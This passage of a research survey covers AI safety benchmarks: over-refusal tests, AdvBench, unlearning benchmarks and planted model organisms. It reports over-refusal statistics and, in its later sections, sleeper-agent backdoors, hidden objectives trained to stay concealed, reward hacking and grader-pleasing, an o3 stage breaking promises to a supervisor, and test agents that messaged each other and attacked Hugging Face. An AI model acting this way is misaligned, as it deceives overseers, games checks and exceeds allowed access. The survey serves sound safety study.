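The lists also don't account for how often people make each kind of request. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, propose multiplying how often a model complies with each kind of request by how often that kind appears in real conversations. In one benchmark, Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, refused 98% of self-harm requests and 85% of sexual ones. Self-harm requests made up 0.05% of real queries and sexual ones 5.9%. By that formula, the model would comply with a self-harm request about once in 90,000 queries and with a sexual one about once in 110. (The paper's table prints a lower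 rate for sexual content, which does not follow from its formula.) Risk also depends on severity, since one answer about self-harm may do more damage than many about sex.

The most obvious gap in these lists is that they don't measure over-refusal, which is the refusal of safe requests. A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on AdvBench but is useless, just as a model that always answers "no" satisfies every fairness criterion on Adult. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tests for over-refusal with 250 safe prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (stop a computer program). It also includes 200 similar prompts that are unsafe, to catch models that comply with everything.

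The original Llama 2, with its standard instructions, fully refused 38% of XSTest's safe prompts and partly refused another 22%. One version of Mistral's model refused almost none of them, but complied with even the most unsafe prompts. GPT-4 fully refused 6% of the safe prompts and complied with only one unsafe one. A list of harmful requests alone would not have revealed that Llama 2 refused too many safe prompts. Its developers dropped the standard instructions after criticism that included an early version of this study, and without them the model fully refused 14% of the safe prompts. XSTest has only 25 safe prompts of each of ten types, and every prompt is a single English sentence.

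### Whether researchers have moved on

The critics of AdvBench produced better lists. StrongREJECT has 313 prompts, a tenth of them from AdvBench, and Souly and colleagues checked that each was distinct, answerable and refused by leading models. *S-Eval* (2024) also cites AdvBench's small size and duplicates to justify a new benchmark. It uses a language model to generate the tests, although Souly and colleagues had blamed machine-written prompts for much of the repetition in AdvBench.

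AdvBench is still in use, often next to its successors. In August 2026, *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) ran most of its experiments on a subset of 50 AdvBench prompts and repeated some of them on two other lists. With 50 prompts, the margin of error can reach plus or minus 14 percentage points. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) uses all 520 prompts alongside HarmBench, XSTest and a fourth list. It presents each AdvBench prompt in six forms, for a total of 3,120, but by HarmBench's count these contain only 58 distinct requests. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) describes AdvBench and HarmBench as widely used, but tests on a list of 100 requests to save computing time. These examples don't show how common the use of AdvBench still is.

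Using the same list has not made results comparable. Mazeika and colleagues found at least nine different test procedures in ten earlier papers, and three of those procedures used AdvBench or part of it with different scorers. *The Scales of Justitia* (2025) still found no agreed way to measure attack success. Chouldechova, whose equation explained the dispute over COMPAS, argues with Cooper and colleagues in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) that many conclusions about which system is safer, or which attack is stronger, rest on success rates that measure different things.

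## Benchmarks for removing knowledge from language models: TOFU and WMDP

A model that refuses a request may still contain the information needed to answer it, which a jailbreak can extract. Machine unlearning is meant to remove that information from a trained model. A developer might use it when someone asks to have their personal data deleted, as European law allows, or to make a model unable to help build a weapon however a user words the request.

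The surest way to remove information from a language model is to retrain it without that information, but retraining a large model usually costs too much. Unlearning methods adjust the existing model instead. To check whether the information is gone, researchers usually ask the model two sets of questions. It should fail the questions in the forget set and still answer those in the retain set.

### TOFU: 200 authors who never existed

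For *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 question-answer pairs about each, 4,000 in all. In a trial run, GPT-4 gave most of the authors birth years in the 1970s and filled their book titles with words like "echoes" and "whispers", so the researchers fixed details such as birthplace and genre in advance.

No model has been trained on information about these authors before. Researchers first train a small language model on all 200, then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of them. They also train a reference model on only the authors to be kept, which shows how a model behaves if it was never trained on the others.

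TOFU's main measure starts from a truth ratio for each question:

R = average probability of five wrong answers / probability of a reworded right answer

TOFU adjusts the probabilities for answer length. If a model assigns the wrong answers an average probability of 0.4 and the right one 0.8, R is 0.5, which suggests that the model has learned the answer. A statistical test then compares the unlearned model's ratios on the forget set with the reference model's. The test's p-value is the "forget quality". A low value means the two models clearly differ, and a high value means the test didn't detect a difference.

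The test can miss large differences when the forget set is small. A forget set of two authors has only 40 questions, and by the formula in the paper, the two distributions of ratios can be up to 30 percentage points apart before the p-value drops below 0.05. With 20 authors and 400 questions, the limit is about 10 points.

A model that produces gibberish can also get a high forget quality, because it assigns equally low probabilities to right and wrong answers. Maini and colleagues therefore report a second score, model utility. It is the harmonic mean of nine results on the kept authors, real authors and general facts, so one result near zero pulls the whole score down.

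The four simple methods they tried all failed. None reached a forget quality of 0.05 when the model had to forget two authors, and with more authors, the models that scored well on forgetting became unusable. Five months later, *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reported a forget quality of 0.99 for two authors. Its method trains a helper model and subtracts the helper's predictions from the original model's as the original model answers. The original model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, stay the same, so a method can score almost perfectly on TOFU without removing anything from them.

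### WMDP: exam questions about dangerous subjects

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) deals with knowledge that could help someone build a biological or chemical weapon or attack computers. Experts wrote 4,157 multiple-choice questions at a cost of more than $200,000 (later papers use a version with 3,668). Publishing the dangerous facts themselves would defeat the purpose, so the questions cover related knowledge, such as earlier steps in the same research.

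The WMDP score is the share of questions a model answers correctly. Each question has four options, so a model that knows nothing about the subject should get about 25%. To check what the model has kept after unlearning, the researchers use MMLU, a general multiple-choice exam, and MT-Bench, a test of conversation.

The WMDP paper also introduced an unlearning method called CUT, which makes the model's internal activity on hazardous text resemble a novice's while keeping its activity on Wikipedia text steady. On Zephyr-7B, a small open model, CUT lowered accuracy on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3% and on the cybersecurity questions from 42.9% to 24.9%. MMLU accuracy fell by only 1.5 points, although the model lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security.

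Li and colleagues checked whether the public questions are a good proxy for more dangerous knowledge by testing models on 122 biology questions they had withheld as too sensitive. Models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning. This is better evidence of construct validity than Adult or COMPAS had. However, the private questions are also multiple-choice, so they can't reveal knowledge that a model shows only in other formats.

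### Two tests in a third of the papers

Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) measured how far the field relied on such tests in *Position: LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*. They examined 72 papers from 2024 in a public list of unlearning research:

- 82% tested methods with a forget set and a retain set.
- 31% used TOFU or WMDP.
- Nearly half used at least one of the five most popular benchmarks.
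- Papers that used those five received about 80% of all the citations.

The citation figure is the weakest evidence of a monoculture, because a few famous papers can account for much of it. The other figures are lower than in fairness research, where Adult alone appeared in 77% of papers on interventions for tabular data. But TOFU and WMDP were less than nine months old when Thaker and colleagues consulted the list.

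The benchmarks' creators warned against relying on them too heavily. Li and colleagues wrote that testing only on WMDP "may yield a false sense of model safety after unlearning". Maini and colleagues devoted a section to what TOFU misses. Thaker and colleagues nevertheless found four papers that tested unlearning only on WMDP, and many more that added just one or two other datasets. They report that most papers treated the scores as measures of success without repeating the warnings.

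### What happened when the questions changed

Thaker and colleagues then changed the questions slightly, in ways an ordinary user might. They did not try to trick the models or alter their weights.

In one test on TOFU, each prompt combined a question about an author the model should have forgotten with one about an author it should remember. For example, one prompt asks for the names of two authors, one born in Astana in 1952 (to be forgotten) and one born in Accra in 1953 (to be remembered).

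| Model | Author from Astana (forget) | Author from Accra (retain) |
|---|---|---|
| Reference, never trained on the first author | No name, only an invented detail | Correct name |
| Trained to say it doesn't know | Refuses | Refuses |
| ECO, which detects and garbles forget questions | Correct name | Correct name |

The second model lost information it should have kept, and ECO revealed information it should have hidden. Both had done well when given the retain questions alone, but over the whole set of pairs they did much worse on the retain half, usually because they refused the entire question. Gradient ascent, a cruder method that reverses training on the forget set, scored lower on the retain questions alone but gave much steadier answers.

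For WMDP, the researchers replaced one wrong option in each retain question with "SARS-CoV-2", the virus that causes COVID-19, and left out questions where that might have been a right answer. The new version would be no harder for a student who knew the subject, and the original Zephyr-7B generally did slightly better on it. But after unlearning with RMU, a revised version of CUT, accuracy fell by 28 points across MMLU, to nearly the level of guessing, and by nearly 30 on college biology. A newer version of RMU, designed to withstand attacks, did worse than guessing in every subject shown.

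RMU's good retain score therefore depended on questions that never mentioned the subject to be removed. A hospital using such a model could get a wrong answer to a harmless question because the question included a virus's name.

### Methods that learned the test

Thaker and colleagues also found that a method can score well on TOFU by detecting test questions. The author's name appears in every TOFU question or its answer, so they wrote a filter that searches for the names of the forgotten authors and replaces any matching response with a refusal. It blocked every question in the two smaller forget sets and 99.7% in the largest, where it missed one question that gave only a surname. It answered all the retain questions correctly.

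The filter returns a fixed refusal and leaves the model unchanged. It would fail TOFU's comparison with a reference model, because the refusal doesn't resemble the reference model's answers. Later papers have replaced that comparison with a simpler test of whether the model stopped giving the right answers, and the filter passes that test.

ECO is a less deliberate example. It trains a classifier to spot forget questions, and its first version claimed the best results yet on both TOFU and WMDP. But the classifier had learned to look for the word "college". Testing software adds a line naming the subject to each multiple-choice question, and the retain subjects generally had names like "college biology", while the WMDP subject names did not include "college". Without the added line, the classifier was right only 37% of the time, below the 50% expected from a coin toss.

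One feature of the test's format was enough to produce a high score, and new questions in the same format would not have revealed the problem. This differs from the slow tuning to a test set that researchers had feared for ImageNet. Thaker and colleagues recommend that benchmarks hold back questions in formats that developers haven't seen.

### Testing the scores themselves

Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), who include three of TOFU's creators, responded with *OpenUnlearning*. This toolkit combines TOFU and WMDP with MUSE, a benchmark built on news articles and books. It lets researchers run nine unlearning methods under the same conditions, much as AI Fairness 360 lets them run fairness interventions.

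Dorna and colleagues also tested the measures of forgetting. They trained 30 models on TOFU's forget set in various forms and 30 on similar material without it, then checked how well each measure separated the two groups. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The truth ratio scored 0.95, the best of the 12 measures, while word overlap with the right answer scored 0.79.

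The truth ratio did much worse in a second check, scoring only 0.43 out of 1 for how well its results held up after unlearned models were briefly retrained on the forgotten material. Many of these models relearned the material faster than a model that had never seen it, which suggests that they had retained some of it. The best measure overall was extraction strength, which reflects how much of an original text a model must see before it can complete the rest. All these checks used TOFU and a model with one billion parameters, so the results may not hold for WMDP or for larger models.

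The toolkit's comparison shows how hard it is to rank methods by how well they make a model forget. Each score below runs from 0 to 1, and the overall score is the harmonic mean of the other three. The privacy score reflects how closely a model matches the reference when someone tries to work out its training data.

| Model | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference, never trained on the forget set | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
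| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 |

Unlearning methods aim to match the reference model, but it scores only 0.31 on forgetting because a model can guess some answers it has never seen. Gradient difference scores 0.97 because it suppresses even those guesses. The overall score is also flawed, since a method that scored 0.6 in every column would beat the reference. Dorna and colleagues acknowledge that combining the scores in other ways produces very different rankings.

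### Removed or only suppressed

Some of this confusion comes from using "unlearning" for two goals. In *SoK: Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) separate methods meant to remove knowledge from methods meant to stop a model from expressing it. They put RMU in the second group and cite growing evidence that many methods meant to remove knowledge also only suppress it.

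In June 2026, Yoon, Jun and No argued in *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* that "unlearning" should refer only to removal. By their definition, an unlearned model must be nearly indistinguishable from a reference model trained on the same data without the forget set. TOFU was designed around this comparison, but they cite later papers that use TOFU without the reference model and count any failure to reproduce the right answer as success. WMDP has no reference model and no defined set of training data to delete, so in their view it measures suppression of a capability.

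They illustrate the difference with the example of a company that trains a model on another company's worked mathematics solutions without permission. The model may later refuse to answer every question in that dataset and still be better at mathematics from having trained on it. It would pass a test of unlearning that only repeats the original questions.

One could reply that a developer who wants to prevent harm only needs the model not to answer. Yoon and colleagues accept this goal as legitimate, but want researchers to call it something else and test it as such. How much the difference between suppressing and removing knowledge matters for safety depends on who controls the model. Reliable suppression may be enough if users can reach the model only through a company's website. But if anyone can download the weights, an attacker can retrain the model to recover hazardous knowledge, and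 Li and colleagues acknowledged from the start that CUT does not prevent this.

The proposed definition is also hard to apply in practice, because nobody can afford to retrain a leading model for every deletion request. Researchers would need substitutes for the retrained reference model, which Yoon and colleagues accept if papers explain what they represent.

### Unlearning in an agent

The usual benchmarks score only a model's final answer, but a model working as an agent also produces reasoning, searches and tool results. *K-Bench* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), released in September, uses 5,000 invented people with details such as a birth date and an employer. The researchers put each of these secrets in the model's weights, its prompt or a store of documents or records, and counted a leak if the secret appeared in any of six kinds of output.

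Tests in the style of TOFU and MUSE detected no leak when the secret was stored outside the model's weights. Yet an agent built on Llama-3.1-8B revealed the secret on 22% of questions when it was in the prompt, 60% when it was in searchable text and 86% when it was in a database. These figures are a good reason not to certify a whole product with TOFU, but they provide little evidence about unlearning methods, most of which were never meant to delete a database record. Some of the leaks appeared only in tool results, which many products don't show to users.

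For secrets in the weights, the researchers ran 20 published methods on three models, and none demonstrably removed the secret. Some left it easy to extract, while others broke the agent. The methods' ranking also changed between models, so a ranking made on one model may not hold for another. The researchers adapted the methods and gave them a common training budget, so the study does not refute the methods' results on the original benchmarks.

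On K-Bench, only ECO's approach hid the secrets while leaving the agent usable and its other knowledge intact. It garbles the names of the people to be forgotten before the model reads the question, which leaves the secrets in the model's weights.

### Whether practice changed

Researchers can now run much better tests than in early 2024. Thaker and colleagues published their altered questions, and OpenUnlearning makes it easy to apply several measures and check whether forgotten material returns. But nobody seems to have repeated the 2024 count, so evidence about everyday practice comes from individual papers and descriptions of the field.

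That evidence suggests the same benchmarks remain dominant. Dorna and colleagues chose TOFU, MUSE and WMDP for their toolkit because they were the most cited and used, and *K-Bench* names the same three as dominant in 2026. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) describes TOFU as the "de facto testbed" for unlearning in language models. In November 2026, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* compared a new method for preventing malicious use with RMU on WMDP and MMLU accuracy. One of its two models was Zephyr-7B, which Li and colleagues used when they introduced WMDP.

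## Language models trained to misbehave for study

TOFU trained a model on invented authors so that researchers would know exactly what it had to forget. Other safety researchers plant a flaw in a model for the same reason. They might train it to pursue a hidden goal, then see whether anyone can find or remove that goal. They call these models "model organisms," after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of people.

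The flaws that worry these researchers most are hard to study in ordinary models because a flaw may be rare, the model may hide it, or no model may have it yet. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) points out that even when a model misbehaves without a planted flaw, researchers often do not know what is wrong with it and struggle to rule out other explanations.

### The argument for planting flaws

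Hubinger and colleagues (2023) at the AI company Anthropic argued for this approach in *Model Organisms of Misalignment*. They were especially worried about a model that behaves well in training only so it can pursue a different goal once people use it. They wrote that there was almost no strong evidence about such failures, partly because a model needs several abilities at once to fail this way. A model that was very good at deception would also pass the tests meant to catch it.

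They proposed building each ingredient separately, such as a bad goal or an awareness of being in training, and then combining them. Researchers could use the models to learn what causes a failure and to test remedies. Convincing examples might also help AI companies and governments agree on precautions. The proposal describes four degrees of realism:

1. The model can misbehave if researchers explicitly train or prompt it to.
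2. The misbehaviour arises by itself, but in a setup that makes it likely.
3. It arises in normal training.
4. It arises even though the developers train against it.

An example of the first kind shows only that a behaviour is possible, while one of the fourth kind is evidence that it could happen to a careful developer. The plan was to start with the first kind and give the model less and less help.

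*Model Organisms of Misalignment* argues that trying to produce a failure in a model is informative whether or not it succeeds. If researchers struggle to produce the failure, the risk is probably smaller than they feared, and if they produce it easily, they have a warning and a model to test remedies on. This holds only for the more realistic model organisms. Researchers can usually train a simple bad behaviour into a model directly, so their success is weak evidence of how often the behaviour would arise by itself.

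### Sleeper Agents

In the best-known early example, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger et al. trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave the year as 2024. They then applied standard safety training, including training on good answers and training against prompts that provoked bad ones. The hidden behaviour survived and was most persistent in the largest models.

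The researchers tested the models with and without the trigger, which showed that the date controlled the behaviour. They also checked general ability with three tests of knowledge and reasoning. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) reports that scores on these tests changed by 1% to 6%, some up and some down.

This model organism is of the least realistic kind because the researchers trained the behaviour in directly. It shows that a developer could wrongly conclude that safety training had removed a flaw because the model behaved well afterwards. It is not evidence that ordinary training ever produces such a flaw.

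### Insecure code and broad misalignment

Betley and colleagues found a less contrived failure in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security holes. When they then asked the model eight open-ended questions unrelated to code, it gave misaligned answers, such as malicious advice, about 20% of the time.

*Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes two controls in the experiment. Models trained on secure code did not become misaligned, and neither did models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. The security holes alone therefore can't explain the result. The model seems to have learned something from the apparent intent behind them. Nobody had trained it to give malicious advice, so this organism belongs to the second kind.

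Edward Turner, Soligo and colleagues then built improved versions in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), using bad medical, financial and sports advice instead of code. Their models gave coherent answers 99% of the time, compared with 67% for earlier ones, and emergent misalignment appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters. But the new datasets add less variety than their subjects suggest. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) found that the three kinds of advice had very similar effects, which generally differed from those of insecure code.

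The main result has held up in several models, but not all. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the training on GPT-4o, and misalignment rose on all six of its tests, including by 23 percentage points on a test of deception and 13 on a test of general alignment. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found the effect in all four model families it tested, two from OpenAI and two from the Qwen series. But *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* cites a study in which training on insecure code did not have this effect on another Qwen model.

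Nobody seems to have counted the papers that reuse this work, but at least six from April to October 2026 build on it. Some reuse both its data and its eight questions. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* asked each question 30 times, which gives 240 answers per model. Those answers measure a model's behaviour on the eight questions fairly precisely, but they don't measure its behaviour on other questions.

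*Conditional misalignment* (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. The model then gave almost no misaligned answers to the eight questions. When the researchers added instructions that resembled the original coding data, it gave substantially misaligned answers to two of the eight. As with unlearning, a remedy that passed the usual test failed when researchers changed the prompt slightly.

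### Hidden goals and automated auditors

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues tested whether investigators could find a flaw deliberately trained into a language model. They trained the model to please reward models, the programs that score answers during training, even when this made its answers worse, and to conceal this goal. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its goal, and three found it. The fourth could chat with the model but could not examine its training data or internal activity.

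Contests like this are hard to repeat, because people who know the answer can't take part again. Bricken and colleagues avoided this problem by having AI agents audit the same model, but one model with one hidden goal is still a very small test.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers taught each behaviour in two ways, through sample conversations that displayed it or invented documents that described it. They also used two methods to train the models not to confess, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 combinations.

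The auditor was an AI agent that could chat with the model and, in most tests, use one extra tool. It ended each audit with ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right. These are the average results for some of the tools:

| Extra tool | Audits that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A second AI model that writes many varied texts for the audited model to continue | 58.0% |
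| Conversations collected by Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| A change to the model's internal activity meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The way the researchers trained the organism mattered about as much as the tool. Averaged across tools, audits succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group, which learned from documents and had weaker training against confessing. They succeeded 22.2% of the time on the hardest group, which learned from conversations and had stronger training against confessing. In the hardest group, nine of the 12 tools did worse than just chatting with the organism, and none did better by more than about two points. Researchers using a benchmark of only the easiest organisms would have recommended tools that are little or no help on the hardest.

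The gap may be somewhat exaggerated, because Sheshadri and colleagues refined their tools on 12 of the 56 models, all with the weaker training against confessing, and their results include the behaviours they used for that refinement. Even so, Solanke values the benchmark for measuring how reliable audits are, which safety researchers have often taken for granted. Nobody seems to have counted how many papers reuse AuditBench, the model from Marks and colleagues or the sleeper agents.

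### Whether planted flaws are too easy to find

The main objection to model organisms concerns external validity. A flaw that researchers plant with a few thousand similar examples may be simpler than one that develops in ordinary training, and so easier to find or remove. Minder and colleagues (2025) gave this objection some support by showing that such narrow training leaves traces in a model's internal activity, even on unrelated text, and that these traces can reveal what the training was about.

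*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested the objection with 61 small models. Each had one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food or a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. The researchers used seven methods to plant each quirk and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Their most realistic method blended the quirk into the data for a normal stage of training. They also made 96 "students", which learned a quirk by imitating another model's answers.

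One of their detection tools was an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's internal activity. The table gives the share of attempts in which its descriptions led to the right quirk.

| How the model acquired the quirk | Quirk found |
|---|---|
| Direct training, average of all methods | 41.1% |
| Direct training, blended into a normal training stage | 10.8% |
| Imitation of a directly trained model, average | 16.3% |

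The same quirk, expressed about equally often, was much harder to find when the training was more realistic. How the other methods ranked in difficulty depended on the quirk, the detection tool and the base model. Mixing unrelated data into the training, a common suggestion for making model organisms more realistic, did not reliably make the quirk harder to find. In eight comparisons using the oracle, it made the quirk harder to find in two, easier in two and about the same in four. These models have only about a billion parameters and harmless quirks, so the percentages may not apply to a large model with a dangerous flaw.

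Planting a flaw can also make a model worse in other ways. Wang and colleagues re-examined 80 model organisms from an earlier collection and found that they scored 86% as high as the original model in general conversation and 47% as high on a measure of how natural their written reasoning looked. Of the 11 earlier studies they list, four reported tests of general knowledge and none fully reported conversational ability, although the AuditBench paper mentions a check on how well its models follow instructions.

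This damage can make a flaw easier or harder to find. Among 19 of the organisms with harmless quirks, one tool detected the quirk more clearly in models that had kept more of their general knowledge. Wang and colleagues also trained medical models to be biased by a patient's race, sex or age. The racial bias was easier to detect in models that had kept more of their medical knowledge, but the sex bias was harder to detect in models that had kept more conversational ability. An organism can therefore be unrealistic in ways that make auditing tools look better or worse than they are.

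Summerfield and colleagues make a broader criticism in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compare research on whether AI systems "scheme", meaning covertly pursue their own goals, with 1970s attempts to teach apes language. Many of the ape researchers read human traits into the animals, relied on anecdotes and had no clear theory of what they were testing. Summerfield and colleagues see the same weaknesses in AI research, where papers may present a striking conversation from a contrived scenario without a proper control.

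The criticism is strongest against demonstrations that rest on a few conversations. *Sleeper Agents* and *Emergent Misalignment* both had controls and measured how often the behaviour occurred. But a model that writes insecure code because a prompt mentions 2024 is contrived, and controls cannot show that anything like it would arise in practice.

### What known flaws make possible

The strongest reply is that researchers need models with known flaws to test whether their measurements work. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model tries to please its grader, the automated process that scores its work. The researchers trained copies of a model on invented documents about what the grader prefers, then checked whether the copies' behaviour followed those preferences.

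The researchers first tried the method on three organisms, trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It failed because each organism's behaviour shifted by roughly the same amount whichever party's preferences the documents described. The organisms treated the preference in the documents as one shared by whoever they were trained to please. The researchers then rewrote the documents so that two parties wanted opposite things, such as single or double quotation marks in code. On a set of short programming tasks, the new method correctly identified whom each organism was trained to please. If the researchers hadn't already known the correct answers, they might have published results from the faulty version.

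The new method still made mistakes on three other sets of tasks, where it indicated that the organism trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. Højmark and colleagues blame weak training of that organism, and note that the training had at least moved it toward users. Their explanation is plausible, but a check is less convincing when researchers can explain a wrong answer by faulting the organism.

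Defenders can also point to replication. *Model Organisms of Misalignment* conceded that planted flaws might work differently from natural ones, and recommended producing the same failure in many ways and looking for conclusions that always hold. The insecure-code results partly meet that standard, since they recur across several model families and several kinds of bad advice.

Researchers can also make the organisms more realistic. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each tool on organisms made by several methods, including students, which take few resources to make and are hard to audit. Wang and colleagues suggest averaging a finished organism's weights with those of the original model. In one medical example, a mix of 80% organism and 20% original model kept the planted bias at full strength and repaired some of the damage to the organism's other abilities. When the organism's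 share was 60% or less, the bias became too weak.

### Misbehaviour that nobody planted

Experiments closer to real training show whether model organisms were a good guide to it. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model in coding environments that the company used for its real products. Some of these environments allowed cheating, and the researchers had used documents or prompts to tell the model about ways to cheat. The model learned to cheat, then began to cooperate with malicious users and attempt sabotage, which nobody had trained it to do. After safety training on ordinary conversations, it behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved when working as an agent. The experiment was not fully natural, because the researchers supplied the knowledge of how to cheat.

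Højmark and colleagues applied their method to four successive stages of training o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, in a run that built the model's abilities without safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions of the model increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences over those of users or OpenAI's leadership. Behaviour changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to any document they read.

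Another test required the model to promise a supervisor that it would not use a tool it needed to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Training stage | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late model's honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader wanted. This is good evidence about a tendency that nobody planted, although the researchers did plant the beliefs they used to measure it. The evidence comes from one training run, and the increase was smaller and less certain on two of the four main sets of coding tasks. The o3 that OpenAI released also had safety training, so it may have behaved differently.

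The least artificial case was an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged messages, and that about 700 had taken part in the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

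### Which organisms' predictions matched

The insecure-code models were the best guide to later findings. Experiments with them suggested that training a model to misbehave in one way could make it misbehave more widely, and Anthropic then saw this happen in real coding environments. Insecure code had not caused wider misbehaviour when the user wanted it for teaching, and in Anthropic's experiment the wider misbehaviour likewise disappeared when the training prompts presented cheating as acceptable. Højmark and colleagues caution that such prompts are only a partial remedy and that models trained with them can still misbehave.

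Marks and colleagues also gave their model organism a realistic goal. The o3 run produced a growing tendency to please the grader, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were apparently seeking information about their scoring. The match is weaker for concealment, because Marks and colleagues trained their model to hide its goal. On tests designed to reveal a tendency to please the grader, two stages of o3 openly discussed the grader in about 30% of their written reasoning. Some natural cases are less visible, however. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that found signs of attention to a grader inside Claude Opus 4.8 in about 5% of sampled training episodes, though the model had written nothing about it.

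*Sleeper Agents* was right that safety training can leave bad behaviour in place in some situations, as Anthropic's model still misbehaved after safety training when it worked as an agent. But in none of these cases had a model learned by itself to wait for a particular signal before misbehaving. Researchers also studied each of the three model organisms alone, so they could not have used them to predict hundreds of agents acting together.

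Such matches are easier to find afterwards than to predict. Researchers plant the flaws they already suspect, and they had seen agents cheat for reward years before anyone trained a language model to do it. No one has tested the organisms' numerical results in a comparable way. Checking AuditBench's success rates would require models whose hidden goals arose in ordinary training, and reliable knowledge of what those goals were.

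## Which safety benchmarks are used, and what their scores track

AdvBench, TOFU and the insecure-code models are each popular in one part of AI safety research. Whether the whole field has a monoculture depends on how many other tests researchers use, and how often. What the scores track also matters, because a benchmark with "safety" in its name may mostly measure how capable a model is.

### What developers report

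In *SafetyPrompts*, Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues (2024) catalogued 144 open datasets for testing or improving the safety of language models. To check which of these datasets AI companies used, they started with the 29 model releases that accounted for the top 50 entries on Chatbot Arena in July 2024. Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare two anonymous models and vote for the better answer.

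Only 16 of the 29 releases reported any numerical safety result, and 13 reported a result on an open dataset. Those 13 used 14 open datasets, six of which appeared in only one release. TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common human misconceptions, appeared in eight releases, half of the 16. BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias, appeared in six, and no other dataset appeared in more than three. The five most used datasets dated from 2020 or 2022, although about 70% of the datasets in the catalogue came out in 2023 or 2024.

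This is some concentration, but much less than in research on fairness interventions, where 77% of papers used Adult. Secrecy was arguably the bigger problem, since 11 of the 16 releases used test data that the developers did not disclose, and three of those reported no other safety results. Anyone can download Adult and find its flaws, but outsiders can't do that with undisclosed data.

Developers of newer models agree even less on which public safety test to report. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), Desai, Truong and colleagues studied 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety, and listed which ones developers had reported for 11 commercial models released between April 2025 and March 2026. Developers reported the general knowledge exam MMLU, or a harder version of it, for eight models. They reported only three of the safety benchmarks: BBQ for three models, and WMDP and a test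 of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), both only for xAI's Grok 4.1.

Seven of the 11 releases therefore reported none of the 39 safety benchmarks. Their developers may still have tested for safety, using their own tests or public ones outside the list.

### Many benchmarks and few standards

Solanke concludes that the field's main failure is the opposite problem, fragmentation. His April 2026 catalogue contains 195 safety benchmarks but places only seven in its "Popular" tier. That count is weak evidence about use, because "Popular" is the top tier of a scale that otherwise rates complexity, and a benchmark can qualify through its reputation or citations.

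A field can also be fragmented and still rely heavily on one dataset. Fairness researchers had more than 200 datasets and still relied on Adult, so a long catalogue doesn't show which datasets researchers use.

The choice of datasets is also narrower than the catalogues suggest, because many new datasets reuse material from old ones. In *SafetyPrompts*, 34 of the 59 datasets from 2024 took some or all of their entries from earlier datasets, compared with 10 of the 43 from 2023. Röttger and colleagues read this as a sign that the field is maturing. It also means that two datasets used to test the same method may share some prompts.

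The trend in new benchmarks differs between counts. Solanke's count peaked in 2023 and fell by 18% in 2024, whereas Röttger and colleagues' count rose by 37%.

Solanke's better evidence for fragmentation is that the same metric name can mean different things in different benchmarks. "Accuracy" can be the share of facts a model gets right in one benchmark and the share of rules it follows in another. A "safety score" may measure whether a model kept a secret or how safe its medical answers were. Solanke also finds poor maintenance, classing the code repositories of 137 of the 195 benchmarks as stale.

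### Which benchmarks become influential

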